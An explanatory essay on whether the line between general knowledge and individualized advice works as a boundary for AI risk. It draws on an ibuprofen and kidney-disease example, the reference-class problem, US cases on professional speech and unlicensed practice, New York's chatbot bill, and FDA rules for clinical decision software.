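# General knowledge versus individualized inference as a boundary for AI risk

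## What general knowledge and individualized inference are

General knowledge is a claim about a class of people, things or procedures rather than any particular case. An individualized inference is a conclusion about one case, drawn by combining general knowledge with the facts of that case. Many rules treat the two differently. For example, anyone may publish the usual dose of a medicine, but telling a certain patient what to take may require a licence. The distinction also appeals to people who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) models, because a chatbot can both recite a textbook and apply it, within seconds, to what a user has typed about themselves, someone else or a project.

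### A painkiller and a patient

Ibuprofen is a common painkiller and a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). For most 200 mg tablets, the NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* (2025) gives a dose of one or two tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart, with no more than six tablets (1,200 mg) in 24 hours. This limit is general knowledge because it was written for adults as a class rather than for a particular person.

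Now suppose that Joan Pritchard, who is 67, asks how much ibuprofen she can take for a sore knee. She has chronic kidney disease and takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, so six tablets a day is the wrong answer for her. NSAIDs such as ibuprofen reduce blood flow through the kidneys, and the National Kidney Foundation's *Pain Medicines and Kidney Disease* (2025) therefore advises people with chronic kidney disease to avoid them, especially if their eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 60. It gives the same advice to people who take ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril. It considers acetaminophen (paracetamol) generally safe for the kidneys at recommended doses. An anti-inflammatory gel can also be safe, because very little of the drug enters the blood.

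Getting from the six-tablet limit to Joan's knee takes five steps:

1. Somebody has the general knowledge: the usual limit, the effect of NSAIDs on the kidneys, the warning for kidney patients.
2. Joan supplies the particulars, which are her age, her disease and her other medicine.
3. Somebody infers that Joan should not take ibuprofen tablets unless a clinician who knows her kidneys agrees.
4. That conclusion goes into a tailored output, meaning an answer, instruction or message whose content depends on the particulars.
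5. Joan acts on the answer. If she does so without checking the reasons for it, she is relying on it.

Different people can carry out these steps. The NHS tells readers that most adults can use ibuprofen but that it may not suit someone with a kidney condition, and leaves Joan to draw the inference. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* leaves it to a doctor, whom buyers should ask first if they have kidney disease, have taken a diuretic or are 60 or older. A chatbot can do every step, from stating the general rule to giving the answer, if Joan types in the right facts.

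She may not know which facts those are. An NSAID can injure the kidneys of someone dehydrated by flu or diarrhoea, according to *Keeping Kidneys Safe* (2018) from the NIDDK, the American government's kidney institute. Few people with a sore knee would think to mention last night's upset stomach. Sometimes nobody draws the inference. Chris, a 42-year-old kidney patient from Lancashire, told the charity Kidney Care UK that he learned only after his transplant that NSAIDs could damage kidney function. He had taken them in the past and doesn't know what effect they had on him.

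### Three senses of "individualized"

Joan's question conflates three meanings of "individualized." A conclusion can be *about* a person. A stranger who worked out from Joan's shopping that she has kidney disease would have made an individualized inference without advising her. An output can be *for* a person, as when a pharmacist fits a recommendation to Joan's condition or a campaign fits a leaflet to her worries. And help can be for a particular *task or plan*. A technician who asks why her cell cultures die on the third day gives many details, but they describe incubators and growth media, and the same answer would help anyone with the same equipment and fault.

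| Field | What is individualized | Is the person affected the person asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A conclusion about a person, and advice for that person | Usually, though a carer or clinician may ask instead |
| Privacy | A conclusion about a person | Usually not: somebody else wants to know |
| Persuasion | A message for a person, often with the help of conclusions about them | Usually not: the sender asks and the recipient reads |
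| Biosecurity | Help for a task or plan | Usually not: any victims are third parties |

Whether a more accurate inference helps or harms the person it is about depends on who asks for it. It protects Joan when she asks about her own knee, but hurts her when an insurer or a stalker is asking. In that case a wrong guess may leave her unaffected, or it may harm her in some other way. In biosecurity, the worry is uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI model than with other available resources. There too, an answer that correctly fits the asker's plan is worse than one that doesn't.

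### Why the step from group to individual can fail

Much everyday reasoning about individuals has this form: most adults can use ibuprofen; Joan is an adult; so Joan can probably use ibuprofen. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is bad advice. True premises guarantee a true conclusion in a deductive argument. Here they only support the conclusion, and one more fact about Joan can remove that support without making either premise false.

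The deeper trouble is that Joan belongs to many groups at once. She is an adult, a woman, a person in her sixties, a kidney patient and a user of lisinopril, and each group has its own rate of kidney injury. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, a reference class being the group over which one measures a rate. Put a little more exactly, the problem arises when Joan belongs to two classes *A* and *B*, neither of which contains the other, and

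P(injury | *A*) ≠ P(injury | *B*).

Data can supply both rates, but data alone are not enough to determine which of the two, if either, is Joan's. John Venn wrote about this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it is a problem for other accounts of probability as well as the one that equates probability with frequency. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor may treat the probability as a degree of belief about a particular patient, but still has to decide which considerations should shape that belief.

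A bad choice of class can be insulting as well as wrong. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, described an evening at his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, and few of its members were. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so she should have seen from his clothes that he was not an attendant.

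Lin, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising risk of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug-related acute kidney injury*, studied two years of records for 702,265 adults in Hampshire, England. Among patients whose doctors had prescribed an NSAID painkiller, they estimated the odds of an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within four months. The odds were 3.98 times as high at ages 60 to 79 as among the youngest adults, 1.61 times as high with chronic kidney disease as without it, and 1.41 times as high with high blood pressure. Each figure is adjusted for the other factors. If the factors neither reinforce nor offset one another, the ratios multiply, and Joan's odds are about nine times those of a young adult with neither condition. That figure is still an average over people who share three of her features. The records also did not cover over-the-counter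 ibuprofen, which is the kind Joan has.

The raw rates from the same study would mislead her badly. Over the two years, 2.8% of people with no NSAID prescription had a kidney-injury alert, compared with 2.1% of people with a single prescription. The difference is more likely to be due to doctors withholding the drug from some of the people at highest risk than to one course of it protecting the kidneys. When the study began, the odds of having a prescription were about half as high for patients with heart failure as for other patients. The rate among people with a prescription therefore reflects doctors' decisions about who should take the drug, as well as any effect of the drug.

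Similar statistics can also measure different things. *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug induced acute kidney injury* (Zhang, Donnan and colleagues, 2017) pooled ten observational studies with about 1.6 million participants. Current NSAID use was associated with 1.73 times the odds of acute kidney injury in the general population and 1.63 times the odds among people with chronic kidney disease. The second figure is close to the 1.61 from Hampshire, but it compares kidney patients on and off the drug, while the Hampshire figure compares NSAID patients with and without kidney disease. Neither figure gives Joan's chance of injury. For that she would need the rate among people like her who take no NSAID, and none of the ten studies reported a baseline rate. Randomized trials do not help much because, as Zhang and colleagues note, they routinely exclude people with chronic kidney disease, so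 the best general evidence about the drug may come from people without Joan's condition.

It isn't obvious which particulars matter, either. Lisinopril is on the American charity's list of reasons to avoid NSAIDs. In a nationwide Japanese study, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (2026), the rate of kidney injury was 3.32 times as high when patients were taking NSAIDs as when they took none of the study drugs, but it was not significantly higher still when they added a drug from lisinopril's broader class. When patients took only diuretics, the rate was 9.89 times as high as when they took none of the drugs. A cautious adviser might still warn about lisinopril but, judging by these figures, would learn more by asking about diuretics.

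Adding particulars until only Joan fits doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves too few people to estimate a rate. Twenty yes-or-no facts sort people into 2²⁰ classes, a little over a million, which is more than the number of Hampshire patients in the study. Most classes would hold few people or none. *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a philosophical paper on statistical evidence, also objects on principle that a reference class with a single member has lost the generality that made it scientific.

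Predictions about many people are easier to check than a prediction about one. Suppose two models estimate the risk of kidney injury for a million patients, and the first model's estimates are all more than 10 percentage points higher than the second's for some sizeable group. The models' average estimates for that group then also differ by more than 10 points, so the group's actual rate, which can be measured, must be more than 5 points away from at least one of them. That model is wrong about the group, and its developers can correct it. This test doesn't work for a single patient such as Joan, because she will either have a kidney injury or not, which leaves no rate to compare with the estimates. A developer can therefore know that its model gives kidney patients sound answers on average without knowing whether its answer to Joan was sound.

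### Group to individual in the courtroom

Judges face this problem whenever a scientist testifies. As *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) puts it, "scientists generalize while courts particularize." Research can establish that benzene causes leukaemia, but the jury must decide whether benzene caused the plaintiff's leukaemia. The paper calls testimony about the general finding *framework evidence* and testimony that applies it to the case *diagnostic evidence*. In its example, a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer sues a doctor who never recommended a mammogram. One expert gives framework evidence by reporting research that puts the best age for a mammogram between 40 and 50. Another, who has seen hundreds of patients, some with histories like hers, gives diagnostic evidence by testifying that somebody should have told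 this woman to have one at 35.

Diagnostic testimony requires an admissible framework, but a framework can be sound without supporting any conclusion about the person in court. Eyewitness research is the standard example. Psychologists know a great deal about what makes identifications go wrong, including the presence of a weapon and a difference in race between witness and suspect. But Faigman and colleagues report that almost all researchers in the field think this work cannot show whether a particular witness was right, or even support a statement such as "the likelihood that the witness made an accurate identification is 27 percent."

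Causation raises the same difficulty in a harder form. A plaintiff must show that the exposure, and not something else, caused their harm. *Differential Etiology*, a later article in this line of work, describes how experts end up arguing this largely from the same group data that showed the exposure *can* cause such harm.

American courts have disagreed about which kind of expert testimony to distrust. In *United States v Smith* (2009), the judge let an expert teach the jury about eyewitness research but forbade any comment on the witnesses in the case, which the court thought would go beyond the science. Two years earlier, in *State v McLean*, a North Carolina appeals court had upheld the exclusion of an eyewitness expert who had not interviewed the witnesses, watched them testify or visited the scene. That court objected to general science that was not tied to the facts of the case. Both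 concerns apply to Joan, who could be harmed by a confident answer about her kidneys or by a leaflet that took no account of them.

### Degrees between "everyone" and "you"

Courts can distinguish the plaintiff from the population, but outside court the line is less clear. Between everyone and Joan there are adults, people over 60, kidney patients, kidney patients with an eGFR below 60, and members of that last group who also take lisinopril and have just had flu. Health bodies publish advice at most of these levels. The National Kidney Foundation says that people with an eGFR of 15 or less should not use suzetrigine, one of the newer painkillers. That warning applies to few readers, but it doesn't identify any of them individually. The word "you" doesn't make advice individualized either, since a printed warning that begins "if your eGFR is lower than 60" is addressed to everyone in that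 group. Political campaigns also write for segments, such as young parents who rent, as well as for single voters.

The number of other people a piece of advice would fit equally well is a rough measure of how individualized it is. The six-tablet limit fits most adults, and the answer to Joan might fit thousands of people. The measure works less well for a task or plan, where one would count other set-ups with the same fault instead of people.

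Because the scale is continuous, a person can also move a question along it by rewording it. Joan can ask what a 67-year-old with chronic kidney disease who takes lisinopril may use for knee pain, without mentioning that she is that person. The question is general in form, but a good answer tells her nearly everything that personal advice would. She, rather than the adviser, then applies the answer to her own case, which takes only a second.

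A rule that lets an AI model share general knowledge but restricts individualized help therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether harm becomes more likely or more serious as an answer moves from the class towards the individual case. The second is whether a model can apply the distinction when it has only what a user chose to type.

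## How the law separates published information from personal advice

American courts have separated published information from personal advice for decades. Legislatures wanted to license doctors, lawyers and investment advisers without licensing the press, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech." The line is meant to show both where a client is most exposed to a bad adviser and where a government has the most power over speech. Only the first purpose has much to do with risk, since a legislature may leave a harmful publication alone simply because the Constitution bars it from acting.

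### A newsletter and its readers

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a small investment firm and had convictions for misappropriating a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud and stealing from a bank. In 1981 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. securities regulator, revoked the firm's registration as an investment adviser and barred Lowe from working with any other adviser. He kept publishing newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. The main newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and a typical issue commented on the markets and recommended particular stocks to buy, sell or hold.

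The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser broadly, including people who advise others for pay "through publications or writings." But it excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation." In *Lowe v. SEC*, the lower courts drew the line in different places. The trial judge considered whether the listener was specific, and let Lowe publish but forbade him to inform subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person. The appeals court considered whether the subject was specific, and would have let him write about interest rates or the likelihood of war, but not sell advice about specific securities.

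The Supreme Court based the distinction on whether advice is tailored to the person receiving it. Justice Stevens, writing for five justices, held that advice about particular stocks does not make a publication personal. Congress had meant to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns," and Lowe's newsletters were not tailored to any subscriber's portfolio. They were also disinterested, because Lowe had no stake in the stocks he recommended. The main newsletter was advertised as twice monthly but had published only eight issues in 15 months. Stevens still counted it as regular, because nothing suggested that Lowe timed the issues to market events. As long as Lowe's dealings with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal," the Act presumptively did not cover his newsletters. Under this test, even an instruction as specific as "Sell this stock on Monday" counts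 as general if 19,000 people receive it and the writer knows nothing about any of them.

Stevens also wrote that the dangers of fraud and overreaching in personal communications "are not replicated" in publications sold on an open market. Justice White disagreed, and he was clearly right about one kind of fraud, "scalping," in which an adviser buys a stock, recommends it, and sells when the followers' purchases push up the price. One client seldom buys enough to move a price, but thousands of subscribers may. White cited a 1963 SEC study that concluded scalping was most dangerous in a service with a large circulation. Stevens conceded the point about circulation but thought that mail-fraud law and other securities rules could deal with the problem.

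White agreed that Lowe should win, but for a different reason. In a concurrence that two other justices joined, he read the Act as covering Lowe but found that the First Amendment did not allow the SEC to stop him from publishing. White then had to explain why a state may license lawyers, whose work is mostly speech, but not editorial writers. He answered that a professional "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and "purports to exercise judgment on behalf of the client" in light of that client's needs and circumstances. Without that personal connection, a licensing rule becomes a restriction on speech and must satisfy the First Amendment.

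A pharmacist who recommends a gel after hearing about Joan Pritchard's kidneys meets White's test, but the NHS does not meet it by publishing a dose for adults. The test does not depend on whether the advice is sound or how much damage it could do. Because of the word "purports", an adviser who only claims to be weighing the client's circumstances is also practising a profession.

### What became of White's test

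Some federal appeals courts turned White's idea into a doctrine of "professional speech," under which states had more freedom to regulate what licensed professionals told their clients. In 2014 the Third Circuit used it to uphold New Jersey's ban on conversion therapy, which aims to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine four years later in *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California had required crisis pregnancy clinics to post notices telling low-income patients that the state paid for some abortions, and it defended the requirement as a regulation of professional speech. The Court saw no persuasive reason to exempt such speech from the ordinary free-speech rules, so it was no longer enough for a state to show that the speaker was exercising judgment for a client. States kept two narrower defences. They may require businesses to disclose uncontroversial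 facts, and they may regulate professional *conduct* in ways that burden speech incidentally, as when a surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation before the patient consents.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to practise conversion therapy on minors. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor there, asked clients about their goals, which for some included changing their attractions or behaviour, and then talked with them. She used no drugs or physical techniques. The lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that Colorado was regulating her speech based on its viewpoint, because the law let her help a client accept a gay identity but not try to change it. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a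 much stricter standard.

Chiles would easily pass White's test because she tailors what she says to each client's circumstances, but that did not help Colorado. The state pointed out that she remained free to share information about sexuality and to criticize the law, and Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, added that she could write papers setting out her views. Justice Gorsuch, for the majority, accepted this but replied that she still could not express the views Colorado disfavoured to clients who wanted to hear them. Her freedom to publish therefore did not excuse the restriction on personal advice. Colorado's case was even weaker because its lawyer had conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the advice Chiles could not.

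The decision leaves much professional regulation in place. Gorsuch distinguished the ban from licensing laws, which have traditionally set the qualifications needed to practise, and from malpractice suits, in which the patient must prove an injury. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting what doctors and counsellors say on a subject, without favouring one side, would be a harder case. Jackson would have upheld the ban as a regulation of medical treatment, quoting White's statement in *Lowe* that a state keeps its power over a profession even when practising it involves speech. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make laws on medical practice harder to defend well beyond conversion therapy.

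### Legal information and legal advice

Every American state restricts the practice of law to lawyers, and the rules against unlicensed practice draw much the same line as *Lowe*. Anyone may publish a book about the law, but New York's highest court has defined legal practice to include "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients."

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) describes what this means for people with debts. Debt-collection cases make up about a quarter of the lawsuits in New York's state courts. In 70 to 90 percent of them the defendant never appears and loses by default, often to a creditor with a meritless claim. New York offers defendants a one-page form on which they can tick their defences, but few people without legal training would recognize some of them, such as "laches," a defence based on the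 creditor's unreasonable delay. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to ask defendants simple questions and tell them which boxes to tick. One volunteer was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners often came to him with legal problems. Both sides agreed that the volunteers would be practising law without a licence. In 2022 Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected them anyway.

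New York's attorney general replied that the state was regulating not speech but "applying legal knowledge, judgment, and skill to the facts of a client's case," which an adviser does before saying anything. On this account, the law restricts the individualized inference rather than the tailored output that follows from it. The Second Circuit disagreed and treated delivering the conclusion as the offence, because New York would presumably not prosecute a volunteer who worked out which boxes to check but told no one. It cited a similar Texas case about a veterinarian who advised people remotely. Texas had penalized him for telling a bird's owner what he had concluded from the bird's records, not for studying them.

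Upsolve's argument had led a trial judge to apply strict scrutiny, a standard that few laws survive, and to block New York from enforcing the rules against it. The Second Circuit accepted the argument but held that the rules were neutral about content, since they covered advice to creditors and debtors alike and left everyone free to discuss the law in public. New York therefore had to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

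Judge Kaplan applied that standard on March 6, 2026 and ruled for New York. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he explains that Upsolve could put its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to tick each box, but could not tell a particular defendant which boxes to tick. He wrote that personal advice is where bad advice is "most likely to be relied upon and thereby cause harm."

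Kaplan's distinction rests on how much defendants rely on each source, since the guide and the volunteer could recommend the same boxes. A frightened defendant would plausibly trust a person across the table more than a pamphlet. But Kaplan decided the case as a matter of law, without hearing evidence on whether defendants do, and he did not weigh the harm from bad advice against the harm to people who get no advice and lose by default. The accuracy of Upsolve's own volunteers did not matter to him either, because he asked whether licensing helps across everyone who might offer such advice to people facing lawsuits. The rule against unlicensed individual advice thus depends on a generalization about advisers, and Upsolve may be an exception to it, as Joan is to the six-tablet limit.

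On March 30, 2026, the day before *Chiles*, the Supreme Court refused to review the Second Circuit's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve then appealed against Kaplan's ruling. In June, Berry and Greenberg's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal* (2026) supported the appeal on behalf of a libertarian think tank. 360 Virtual Drone Services, which has its own licensing dispute, has tried to use *Chiles* more directly. After the Supreme Court refused to hear its case in April, its *Petition for Rehearing* (2026) argued that the Court should reconsider because of *Chiles*. These cases matter because *Chiles* concerned what a licensed person may say, whereas Upsolve's volunteers want to speak without a licence.

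### Chatbots and the licensing line

Kaplan could distinguish the guide from the volunteer because a guide can't ask questions. Suppose somebody loads Upsolve's guide into a chatbot, which asks a defendant when the debt arose and how she received the court papers, and then tells her which three boxes to tick. The chatbot has done the volunteer's job using text that anyone may publish. Like a newsletter, it is available to everyone, but it can give each user a different answer.

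New York's S7263, a bill introduced in April 2025, would restrict what chatbots can say. According to the law firm Dechert, the version that reached the Senate floor in March 2026 would stop a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws forbid an unlicensed person to give. That condition preserves the line between information and advice, even though the bill names both. A New Yorker needs no licence to publish a guide to debt cases, so a chatbot that only recited one should be safe, but one that told a particular defendant which boxes to check probably would not be.

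Courts would have to decide everything in between, and the bill's terms would leave them to guess where lawful information ends. The bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals, but Bloomberg Law's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that its terms go far beyond a chatbot that invents a bar number. Judges already make such decisions about people. A New York court once held that a paralegal had practised law by using "independent judgment" to help a client fill in a form without a lawyer's supervision. It is less clear how to apply that standard to software, which might select a box by following a fixed list of questions or by drawing on what it learned in training.

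The bill would let users sue for their actual losses, and for their legal costs if the violation was wilful. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, notes that the bill covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not an outside developer that only licenses the underlying technology. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model would presumably be covered. Telling users they are talking to a machine would not be a defence, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. If the rule exists because people rely on chatbots, this makes sense only if they keep relying on them after reading such a notice.

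S7263 is not law. The Senate amended it after March, and the new text, on the New York State Senate's page for *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), identifies the covered professions by listing articles of the state's licensing law. The last action recorded in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) sent the bill to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026. If it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year session closes at the end of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* lists a Missouri bill on AI and unlicensed legal practice. Illinois and Nevada already restrict AI in licensed mental-health care. Gluck and Fryc sort state chatbot bills by subject and put limits on professional-level medical, legal and financial advice in a separate category.

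### Britain's category between guidance and advice

Under the American rules, an adviser can address the general public without a licence or get a licence to advise individuals. British financial regulation now allows a third option. Under UK law, a recommendation about an investment is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the recipient or bases it on the recipient's circumstances, and firms that make personal recommendations have heavy duties. Many firms therefore gave ordinary customers only generic guidance, even when they could see from a customer's account that the customer was making a common and expensive mistake. Since April 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, has allowed authorized firms to offer targeted support, which falls between generic guidance and a personal recommendation.

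A firm starts with a common problem, such as saving too little for retirement, keeping a large sum in cash for years or drawing down a pension too quickly. It defines a group of customers who have the problem and share certain other features, and prepares a suggestion that suits the group. When a customer fits the definition, the firm can offer her the suggestion, provided it explains that it designed the suggestion for people in her position and has not assessed all her circumstances.

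Suppose Joan, who is 67, is withdrawing a tenth of her pension pot each year. Her provider could tell her that people who withdraw at that rate risk running out of money, and suggest a lower rate. Unlike a full financial adviser, it would not have to ask whether she expects an inheritance or has a second pension elsewhere, either of which might make the suggestion wrong for her.

In effect, the firm picks Joan's reference class before it meets her. The choice is in writing, so the FCA can question it, and the firm can check how everyone who received the same suggestion fared. The problem of which class Joan belongs in remains, and some customers will get a suggestion that suits their group but not them. The FCA accepted that drawback because the usual alternative was no help at all, a consideration that Kaplan left to New York's legislature.

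### Teaching someone who means harm

Licensing rules protect the person who receives the advice. When that person might use it to cause harm, the law has to protect other people, and two American criminal statutes do this in different ways.

Federal law forbids material support for terrorism, which includes training. Section 2339A of title 18 of the US Code defines training as "instruction or teaching designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge." The statute distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing about it. Despite the similar wording, this differs from the distinction between general knowledge and individualized inference. A lecturer can teach a specific skill to a hall full of strangers without using any facts about them. A method for wiring a detonator is a specific skill under the statute, but it is also general knowledge in the sense of a claim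 about a class of things.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered how far this reaches. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government had designated a terrorist organization, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court held that this was a specific skill and that Congress could forbid them to teach it, even though the government was restricting speech because of its content, as the Court stressed again in *Chiles*. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy. The ban on helping designated groups is in a neighbouring provision, section 2339B, which applies to speakers who know what kind of organization they are helping, even if they don't want to further its attacks. Although the plaintiffs could not teach the group, they could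 still have published a book on international law or campaigned independently for the group's cause.

Section 2339A applies regardless of who the recipient is, but it has a stricter requirement for the speaker's state of mind. The speaker must provide support "knowing or intending" that it will go towards one of a list of violent crimes.

Section 842(p) of the same title, which Congress passed in 1999, is the statute that comes closest to separating publication from personal instruction. It covers teaching people to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. Its first offence applies to any audience, including the general public, but only if the speaker acts "with the intent that the teaching, demonstration, or information be used for" a federal crime of violence. The second applies to instruction given to a particular person,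 and requires only that the speaker act "knowing that such person intends to use" it for such a crime.

A chemist who publishes a detailed book on explosives for the mining industry may be nearly certain that some reader will misuse it. She has not committed the first offence, because she doesn't want anyone to misuse it, or the second, because she doesn't know of any particular reader who will. If a man then tells her that he plans to bomb a courthouse and she explains a chapter to him, she commits the second offence, even if she hopes he will lose his nerve. Congress made knowledge sufficient without intent only when that knowledge is about a particular person, so her near-certainty about her readers as a group is not enough.

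If the chemist hands him the book unaltered, knowing what he intends, she has still distributed the information to him. White's test requires an adviser to use, or claim to use, the client's circumstances in forming a judgment, so a rule modelled on it would let the chemist hand over the book. Section 842(p) requires only one fact about the recipient, his purpose, which need not affect what he receives. A rule modelled on that section would let an unlicensed stranger tell Joan what to take for her knee.

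The purpose test is hard to apply to a chatbot. If a user types that he plans to bomb a courthouse, it may be that no employee of the company has read it. Section 842(p) was written with a person's knowledge in mind, and it does not settle whether a company knows what its model has processed. The user also controls whether to disclose his purpose. Joan has good reason to mention her kidneys, but the bomber gets a more useful answer if he describes his materials in detail and leaves out the courthouse.

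## How medical device rules treat patient-specific software

Medical device law regulates products, unlike licensing laws, which regulate people who give advice. In the United States and the European Union, software alone can be a medical device. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker must then follow the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which for many devices require permission before sale.

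For software used by patients, the FDA draws roughly the same line as *Lowe*, leaving medical reference works alone and regulating software that tailors its advice to an individual. In 2016, Congress set a different rule for software used by clinicians. Software that uses a patient's records to recommend something to her doctor can fall outside device law altogether, as long as the doctor can check the basis for the recommendation, but software that sends the same recommendation to the patient is a device.

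### Four conditions for clinicians' software

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, and software must meet four conditions to qualify. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, sets out how the agency interprets them:

1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
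2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which may be about one patient or may be general, like a treatment guideline.
3. It gives or supports recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

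Suppose Joan's doctor starts to prescribe naproxen, another NSAID, and the records system warns that NSAIDs can interact with the lisinopril she already takes. That warning is an individualized inference from a drug label and Joan's medication list. The FDA nevertheless lists this kind of warning as a non-device function, provided the doctor can see what it is based on.

The FDA uses pairs of nearly identical tools to show when it would enforce device rules. It doesn't intend to enforce them against a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the tool if it used the same data to predict the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The agency also doesn't intend to enforce the rules against a tool that suggests a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital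 stays and past antibiotics. It would enforce them if the tool also analysed spectroscopy data, which record how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose a bacterial infection.

Each of these tools produces a conclusion about an individual patient, and the two heart tools use the same facts. The FDA treats the tools differently, so the distinction can't depend on how closely the software tailors its output to the patient.

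The antibiotic tools differ in their inputs. A doctor can check a suggestion against the symptoms and hospital stays in a patient's chart, but few doctors could tell from a spectrum whether software had read it correctly. This is a plausible reason to keep images and signals out of the exemption, though the reason the FDA gives is that it had long regulated such products as devices.

The difference between information and signals is sometimes small. Software may use a single glucose result from a laboratory, but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which the FDA calls a pattern. It may summarize a radiologist's written findings, but not measure anything in the image. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling. It counts even five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device even if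 it only recommends follow-up tests.

### Automation bias and urgency

The heart tools differ only in how soon the doctor would have to act. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to "over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system." It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. Joan's doctor would make an error of commission if she prescribed naproxen because the software ranked it first, even though Joan's chart listed chronic kidney disease. She would make an error of omission if she forgot to check Joan's kidneys because the usual warning hadn't appeared.

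The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as failing the requirement of independent review, however well the software presents its reasons. According to the agency, automation bias increases when people must act urgently, because they can't adequately consider other information. A doctor who receives a long-term risk estimate can look up the studies behind it, order another test or discuss it at the next appointment, but has little time for any of that when told that a patient may have a heart attack tonight. Software that scans records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device. For the same reason, the FDA is lenient towards a tool that refers patients with chronic low back pain either to a surgeon or to conservative care, but not towards one that recommends care for back pain after an accident.

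Besides time to think, the doctor needs information to check. Two of the FDA's examples are programs that rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The one that ranks chemotherapy drugs isn't a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The one for depression treatments is a device, because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. In effect, the FDA wants the doctor to see which reference class the software has used. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data, which matters for someone like Joan, whose records may list her kidney disease but not last night's upset stomach.

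The legal test is based on the maker's intention, so software can qualify by giving clinicians the time and material to check its recommendations, even if most of them accept the recommendations without checking. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't generally require evidence that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

### One recommendation instead of a list

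The FDA used to interpret the exemption more narrowly. The Act refers to "recommendations," and the agency's 2022 guidance took the plural to mean that software had to offer the clinician a list of options. Software that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment was not exempt. The law firm Covington notes that this seemed to require a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate.

The 2026 guidance keeps that interpretation but changes how the FDA enforces it. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA will exercise "enforcement discretion," meaning that it doesn't intend to apply device requirements. This policy covers the long-term heart tool and the simpler antibiotic tool. Congress exempted the system that warns about Joan's lisinopril, but the FDA could withdraw its leniency toward these two tools by issuing new guidance,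 so their makers have less security. Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. That decision may be the hardest part of the inference when a patient has several conditions.

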